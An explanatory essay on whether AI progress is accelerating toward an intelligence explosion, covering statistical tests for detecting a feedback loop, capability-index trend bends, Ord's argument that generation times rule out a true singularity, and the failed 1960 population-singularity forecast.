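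This is because a small acceleration takes time to build up. After $k$ improvements, the logarithms of the two rates differ by $k\ell$, and the evidence from a single wait grows roughly with the square of that difference. Adding the squares over $n$ waits gives about $\ell^2n^3/3$. A fixed level of confidence requires a fixed total, so $n^3$ must grow as $1/\ell^2$. The number of waits doesn't have to grow faster than this because doubling it gives about eight times as much evidence.

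### How late the answer comes

To illustrate the test, Li and colleagues use Chan and colleagues' central estimates, with $\lambda-\beta = 0.39$ and a starting pace of one doubling every 4.5 months. The table gives the results at 5% error. Its last column shows the time left before the model reaches infinity, with the range that covers 90% of cases.

| Size of each improvement | Rise in arrival rate each time | Improvements needed | Average months elapsed | Average months left |
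|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 (9.4–10.8) |
| 10% | 3.8% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 (4.4–6.9) |
| Doubling | 31% | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 (0.9–2.8) |
| Tenfold | 145% | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 (0.1–0.6) |

Small improvements require many more observations but give an earlier answer, because they arrive so often that the luck in individual waits averages out. After 130 improvements of 1%, capability is less than four times its starting level, and progress is about 1.7 times as fast as at the start. With improvements that double capability, the observer has to wait until capability has grown 512-fold and progress is more than 11 times as fast, which people would probably notice without a statistical test.

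The breakthroughs that make the news resemble the bottom rows more than the top one, so they give poor warning. Li and colleagues calculate that when each improvement is a doubling, a response that takes 12 months must begin while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months to have a 95% chance of being ready in time. Their example starts with an expected doubling time of 4.5 months, so even a response begun on the first day would have a lower chance than that.

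Li and colleagues say that these figures are not forecasts. The size of an improvement has no direct counterpart in real data, and the estimate of 0.39 for $\lambda-\beta$ is very uncertain. The table is more useful for showing how much the warning time depends on whether progress comes in many small steps or a few large ones.

### What the public would need to know

Li and colleagues made the test as easy as possible by giving the observer the starting rate, the acceleration to look for and the date of every improvement. People outside the AI companies know none of these.

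An observer who doesn't know the starting rate has to estimate it from the same record and can only compare later waits with earlier ones, which leaves about a quarter of the evidence. Since evidence grows with the cube of $n$, the observer needs about 1.59 times as many improvements to make up the loss. Li and colleagues suggest this figure but have not proved it. If it holds, the observer needs about 206 improvements of 1% instead of 130, which leaves seven and a half months instead of ten. With doublings, the number rises from 9 to about 14, which leaves about two weeks.

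Detection is harder when the acceleration is unknown. A loop could be so weak that the waits barely shorten, and no fixed number of observations can rule out every such loop, so the observer has to decide in advance how much acceleration would matter. The test also assumes that any acceleration began with the first observation, but it might have begun years earlier or halfway through the record. Rerunning the test after every new model also raises the false alarm rate above 5%.

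The public record of improvements is far from complete. Li and colleagues assume an ideal observer who sees every effective idea when it arrives, but they note that real observers see manuscripts, experiments and model releases. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including the company's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. According to the website Globaia, METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up in November was higher than the figure in the company's own model documentation, mainly because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

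Combining many small improvements into one release makes it only slightly harder to tell acceleration from steady progress. Suppose a company combines 65 improvements of 1% in each release. Random variation in the 65 separate waits largely averages out. By a rough calculation from the same model, an observer who knew the starting rate, the contents of each release and its true completion date could tell the two apart after only two releases, with an error of about 6%. But if the company delays a finished model for three months, or leaves out half of its improvements, the observer will mistake a publishing decision for a change in the pace of research.

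The model also assumes that all improvements are equally large, but AI improvements range from minor fixes in training code to the invention of the transformer. Li and colleagues prove that unequal improvements make the date of the model's singularity less predictable, even if the average date is the same. They also complicate the test, because the arrival rate no longer rises by the same percentage each time, and someone who knows only the dates can't correct for this.

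The events in this model are improvements that make AI better, but most lists of breakthroughs count results, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that mainly show what an existing AI system can do. To apply the test to the famous results of 2026, someone would have to trace each one back to the improvements that made it possible and find out when those occurred.

### Measuring capability instead of counting events

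Researchers can avoid some of these problems by looking for a bend in the trend of a capability score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and tested whether it could detect a sudden acceleration. The researchers simulated models and benchmark scores, made the models start improving twice as fast, and fitted two straight lines that met at a bend. With moderate noise, the method detected the change within two or three months.

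The method also raised false alarms in an average of 38% of simulations with no acceleration, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has just doubled in speed. Even if the method never missed a real doubling, an alarm would raise that chance only to about 23%. The paper therefore recommends the method for flagging possible accelerations that need further investigation.

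On real data, the method found a bend in April 2024, after which scores rose 1.95 times as fast, just short of the doubling it was meant to detect. Other evidence makes this bend more credible than a single alarm. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reported a 90% acceleration in its index from the same month and cited a 40% acceleration in METR's task horizon from October 2024. But the two measures cover many of the same models, so they are not independent.

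Telling a single increase in speed from continuing acceleration is harder. In its April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola. It fitted each curve to early data, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process. This is fairer than comparing how well the curves fit past data, which favors more flexible curves.

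A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for others, predicted best across the three measures that showed acceleration. The reasoning line rose two to three times as fast. But several curves that keep bending upwards also predicted well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. Ge and colleagues had a similar problem with their S-curves, which fitted the same task horizons that others read as exponential growth. Several years of data showed that progress had sped up, but not whether it was still speeding up.

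The fourth measure, built from an unusual set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and can't use outside tools, and companies have not focused on training them for such conditions. Epoch AI adds that it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change.

A single strong model can also look like the start of a new trend. In April, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend line. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* records that Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, scored close to that line again. Opus 4.7 was the weaker model and left the record unchanged, but its score showed that not every new Claude model shared the jump. Todd warned around the same time that one outstanding result might come from an unusually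 large increase in training compute that couldn't continue.

### Acceleration and its cause

Even with a perfect record, a clear result from the test by Li and colleagues would show only that improvements were arriving faster. Growing inputs could still be the cause.

Growing inputs and a feedback loop produce slightly different patterns. If a company's inputs grow by a fixed percentage each month and the rate of improvements grows with them, that rate rises by about the same *amount* with each improvement, whereas in a feedback loop it rises by the same *percentage*. The two patterns are almost identical at first, as simple and compound interest are over the first few years.

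In the example with 1% improvements, inputs that doubled the arrival rate every 11 or 12 months would at first produce the same acceleration as the loop. An industry whose computing capacity more than triples each year could easily achieve that. After 130 improvements, an observer could confidently reject steady progress but, by a rough calculation, would still choose wrongly between growing inputs and a loop about 40% of the time. Reducing that error to 5% would take about 300 improvements, by which point five months would be left instead of ten. Checking records of spending and computing power would be a much quicker way to distinguish the two.

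Companies can also ask their researchers where the gains came from. In its April report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged that its capability trend had bent upwards but said the slope alone could not explain why. The company interviewed the people behind the advances and concluded that AI had not given them significant help. In the first weeks of using the model internally, staff had credited it with several major research contributions. When Anthropic checked, each was real but smaller than they had thought, or different in kind. In some cases, what looked like a discovery was the model carefully carrying out a researcher's plan.

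Outsiders can't check those interviews, and Anthropic withheld the details of the advances as too sensitive. Seven months later, METR examined another steep rise in the company's scores and guessed that AI was responsible for most of it. Both judgements could be right, since AI's role in the work was growing quickly. But they attribute similar accelerations in scores to opposite causes, and both relied on evidence about how people had done the research.

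## Whether shorter gaps can end in a singularity

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, regards METR's assessment of Anthropic as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating on a fixed supply of chips. If AI did keep speeding up its own development in this way, with the returns ratio $r$ above 1, the simplest equation for the loop would reach infinity at a finite date.

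The table applies that equation to the central estimates used by Chan and colleagues to show when each doubling would occur. It assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before.

| Doubling | Length, months | Total, months | Software quality (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 7.9 | 4 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 8 |
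| 4th | 2.0 | 12.6 | 16 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 32 |
| 6th | 1.2 | 15.2 | 64 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.1 | 128 |
| 8th | 0.7 | 16.8 | 256 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 512 |
| All later doublings | 1.7 | 19.0 | no limit |

The whole series adds up to $4.5/(1-0.763)$, or about 19 months. The last row is much harder to believe than the others. The tenth doubling would take 12 days, the twentieth 19 hours and the thirtieth less than 80 minutes. In that time, AI systems would have to find improvements that double the quality of their own software, test them and put them to use.

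### The time one turn takes

In the standard equation, every improvement feeds back at once. Ord objects that real improvement happens in steps. An AI system helps to design a better one, the company trains and deploys it, and only then can the new system contribute to the next design. He compares this to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. If the loudspeaker is 30 metres away, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to get back, so the volume rises in steps. Those steps are often too short to hear, but the steps in AI research could last months or years.

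Ord writes $T_n$ for the generation time of the $n$th turn, which is the length of its step, and $\Delta A_n$ for the gain in capability that it brings. He proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

$$\sum T_n \text{ is finite} \quad\text{and}\quad \sum \Delta A_n \text{ grows without limit}$$

A finite number of turns, each with a finite gain, can only produce a finite capability. A singularity therefore requires infinitely many turns before its date, and their total gain must have no upper limit.

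Shrinking generation times can lead to a singularity only if their total stays finite. If the generations take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year and so on, the total grows without limit and there is no singularity, although it takes more than 12,000 generations to pass 10 years. If the times instead halve, as in Solomonoff's series, from 1 year to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total never passes 2 years, and there is a singularity at the 2-year mark as long as the gains add up without limit.

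If turns shrink too slowly, there is no singularity, however much capability grows with each turn. Ord gives two extreme examples. In the first, the turns take 1, 1/2, 1/3 of a year and so on, and each turn multiplies capability by 2 raised to the power of its current level. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and after the fourth turn, just over two years in, it has more than 600 digits. There is still no singularity. In the second example, the $n$th turn takes $1/n^{1.01}$ years and adds only $1/n$ to capability. This leads to a singularity after about 100 years, but by year 90 capability has risen by only about 225.

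Only the second process goes to infinity, but anyone living through them would find the first far more dramatic. You can't predict much about how much will change in the next few years from whether a curve contains a singularity.

### A shortest possible turn

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops that improve AI take decades, such as developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines. Better pretraining methods take months. An agent can rewrite its own scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools and instructions) in seconds, but the model inside stays the same, so the improvements would probably soon run out. AI could also speed up training, which would bring the next model sooner, but Ord expects this speedup to reach a limit too.

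Suppose the first four turns take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and each doubles capability. If the halving continued, the next turns would take 1.5 and 0.75 months, and the singularity would come at month 48. If no turn could take less than 3 months, the fifth would end at month 48 and the sixth at month 51, and there would never be a singularity. Capability would still multiply by 16 each year, compared with growth of about 41% a year during the first turn. In the five years after the turns stopped getting shorter, it would grow about a million-fold.

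The two histories are identical until month 45, so someone who had seen the gaps shrink from 24 months to 12, 6 and 3 could not tell from those numbers which one they were in. Ord points out more generally that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, measurements over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity. It would be more useful to know how much shorter the remaining steps, such as training and testing, can get.

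He sketches a likely course for an intelligence explosion in which each turn multiplies capability by the same factor. Progress starts out exponential, at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the turns get shorter and growth becomes super-exponential. Once the turns can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again at a much higher rate, then levels off as AI approaches some limit. A hyperbola might fit the second stage very well, and people living through it could easily conclude that a singularity was coming.

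In continuous equations, growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity is limited to a narrow range between exponential and hyperbolic growth. But Ord considers this kind of growth the default form of explosive growth when improvement comes in turns that can't become arbitrarily short.

### Three intervals that are easy to confuse

When people say that the gaps in AI are shrinking, they may mean the generation time, the time capability takes to double, or the time between public surprises. Ord relates the first two by a formula. If the $n$th turn raises capability from $A_{n-1}$ to $A_n$, the doubling time during that turn is

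$$D_n = \frac{T_n}{\log_2(A_n/A_{n-1})}$$

A three-month turn that quadruples capability doubles it twice, so its doubling time is a month and a half. In the next table, every turn takes three months, but each multiplies capability by twice the factor of the one before.

| Turn | Generation time, months | Capability multiplied by | Doubling time, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2nd | 3 | 4 | 1.5 |
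| 3rd | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| 4th | 3 | 16 | 0.75 |
| 10th | 3 | 1,024 | 0.3 |

The doubling time shrinks towards zero, but the generation time stays the same. Only four generations fit into a year, so capability is finite at every date. A chart of doubling times could therefore look like evidence of an approaching singularity even though there won't be one.

The calendar based on the estimates by Chan and colleagues is also made up of doubling times, and its ninth doubling takes about 16 days. If a turn of the loop still took three months at that stage, it would have to improve the software more than 50-fold to keep to the schedule. Otherwise, the turns would have to become much shorter.

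The time between public surprises also depends on publishing schedules, the number of problems tried and forecasters' expectations, none of which affects the generation time. A company could go through several turns in private, with no public surprises, and then release only the last model.

Even the release dates of new models can mislead. Suppose a company has three teams, starting three months apart, and each takes nine months to build a model. The company releases a new model every three months, but a turn of the loop still takes nine, because a new model can help only with projects that haven't finished. With nine teams starting a month apart, the gap between releases would fall by two-thirds, to one month, but the generation time would stay the same.

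A run of surprises is therefore weak evidence about doubling times, even if each comes from a new and stronger model, and almost no evidence about generation times. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

### What a delay does to the explosion

Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. In their version of the standard equation, an improvement adds to the research workforce only after a delay of $D$ months, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on the current state of the art:

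$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A(t)^{1-\beta}\,\big(k\,A(t-D)\big)^{\lambda}$$

A fixed delay of $D$ months removes the singularity, for any positive $D$ and any $r$. For the next $D$ months, all the research comes from systems that companies have already developed. Those systems are a finite workforce, so they make finite progress, and the same is true in every later period of $D$ months.

Growth remains explosive if $r$ is above 1. With a three-month delay and the estimates from Chan and colleagues, the *number* of doublings completed so far eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. In a rough calculation, a 512-fold improvement takes about 34 months instead of 17. The calculation keeps the starting conditions of the 19-month calendar and assumes that software quality was constant beforehand. The first doubling takes a little over six months and the ninth about two, so later doublings take less time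 than the delay.

Seventeen extra months would help people prepare, but the delay doesn't make the explosion mild. The proof also assumes that all the feedback is delayed. Li and colleagues note that it doesn't cover a system with a second, instant feedback channel, such as a better tool that every agent could start using at once. Ord's argument about scaffolds suggests that such channels would run out of improvements, but that is a judgement about technology, not a theorem. The singularity would also return if AI kept shortening the delay quickly enough and without limit.

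These results affect how to read economic models that predict a date for a singularity. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and they get a singularity within six years. Ord cites their work as an example of the continuous approach. The six-year figure is better understood as a warning of extremely fast growth than as the date when anything becomes infinite.

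### The population singularity of November 2026

A hyperbola can fit a long stretch of past data and still give a worthless date. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) predicted that world population would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years. Its reasoning resembles the argument for an AI feedback loop. In most species, crowding slows growth because individuals compete for food. But humans can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at overcoming natural dangers, and its growth rate may rise with its size.

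They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The result was

$$N = \frac{1.79\times10^{11}}{\tau^{0.99}}$$

where $\tau$ is the number of years left until the date. The curve typically missed the estimates by only about 7%, and the margin of error on the date was 5.5 years. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

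The curve even passed a test on new data. In 1987, Umpleby published an update in *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. Population then fell behind the curve, around 2000 according to *End of the world in 2026?*. The formula gives about 27 billion people for 2020, when there were fewer than 8 billion. When the predicted day passed last month, the population was a little over 8 billion.

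The growth rate fell behind the curve before the total population did. To stay on the curve, the population had to grow by 1.5% a year in 1960 and 2.5% in 1987. The actual rate peaked at just over 2% in the 1960s and had fallen below 2% by 1987. The population was still ahead of the curve in 1987 only because during the 1960s it had grown faster than the formula required. On the curve, each doubling takes about half as long as the one before, but the population took about 39 years to go from 3 billion to 6 billion and about 48 years to go from 4 billion to 8 billion.

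For AI, this suggests watching whether the next doubling takes less time than the last, because a capability score can stay close to a hyperbola for years after acceleration has stopped.

Ord's theorem explains why the prediction could never have come true. With one year left, the formula required population to double in about six months, which is shorter than a pregnancy. But population stopped following the curve decades before nearing that limit, because people had fewer children. Similarly, the time needed to train a model may rule out a singularity in AI, but a shortage of chips or money, or a decision to slow down, could end the acceleration much sooner.

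Later work also casts doubt on how well the 1960 curve fits two thousand years of data. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko re-examined the pattern with data up to 2023 and found that growth became hyperbolic only around 1700. Extending the curve for growth since then gives a singularity in 2030. The 1960 curve had fitted several different kinds of growth reasonably well, which is easier when the early estimates are rough.

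Ord argues that a hyperbolic model can still describe part of a process better than an exponential does, even if it breaks down later. The population formula gave good totals for more than 30 years after its publication, so it would have been useful to someone in 1960 planning for 1990.

### When only the measure goes to infinity

World population at least counts something definite, but some measures of AI could reach infinity without AI doing anything extraordinary. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it fails. Suppose an AI system has a 4% chance of failing in any hour of work, and that chance falls by one percentage point a month. The average time between failures is 25 hours at the start, 33 after one month, 50 after two and 100 after three. After four months, the failure rate is zero and the average time is infinite. A steady decline in the failure rate has produced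 a hyperbola with a singularity in the strict sense.

Ord thinks the task horizon behaves somewhat like this. A model that never failed at the kind of task in METR's tests, however long the task, would have an infinite horizon. It might still learn slowly or lack creativity, and another model might solve much harder problems. In practice, the measurement would break down before a model reached that point, because METR's tests contain only tasks of finite length. But doublings of the horizon could come faster and faster just because models had few ways left to fail.

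This problem arises when one measure can grow without limit while another has a maximum, as with hours between failures and the percentage of tasks completed. Switching to a logarithmic scale doesn't cause it, because if a quantity goes to infinity on a certain date, so does its logarithm.

### Great change without a singularity

The first nine doublings in the calendar take progress to 11 times its old pace, and none of them requires an infinity. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They think this is likely even without recursive self-improvement, and even if computing power soon stopped growing and algorithms improved more slowly. They argue that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the amount of thinking AI systems can do grows hundreds of times faster,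 so total research effort would rise very quickly once AI can replace human researchers.

To show what this would be like, they imagine the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if he and the other participants had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a different and much riskier course.

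People and institutions would not speed up along with the technology, so elections and court cases would take as long as they do now. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most, and fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development, to speed up less.

Ord also describes two dangers specific to AI. If each new model is a much larger advance than the last, society loses the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems before it faces very powerful ones. A company a few months ahead of its rivals could also gain a far larger lead in capability. Both dangers grow as monthly progress increases, whether or not the generation time has a lower limit.

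Chan and colleagues propose preparing for this with measures including a speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities. The limit would apply to the doubling time, so a government could enforce it without knowing whether the time taken by each turn of the loop could approach zero. The government would need reliable measurements of capability inside the companies, including the capability of unreleased models.
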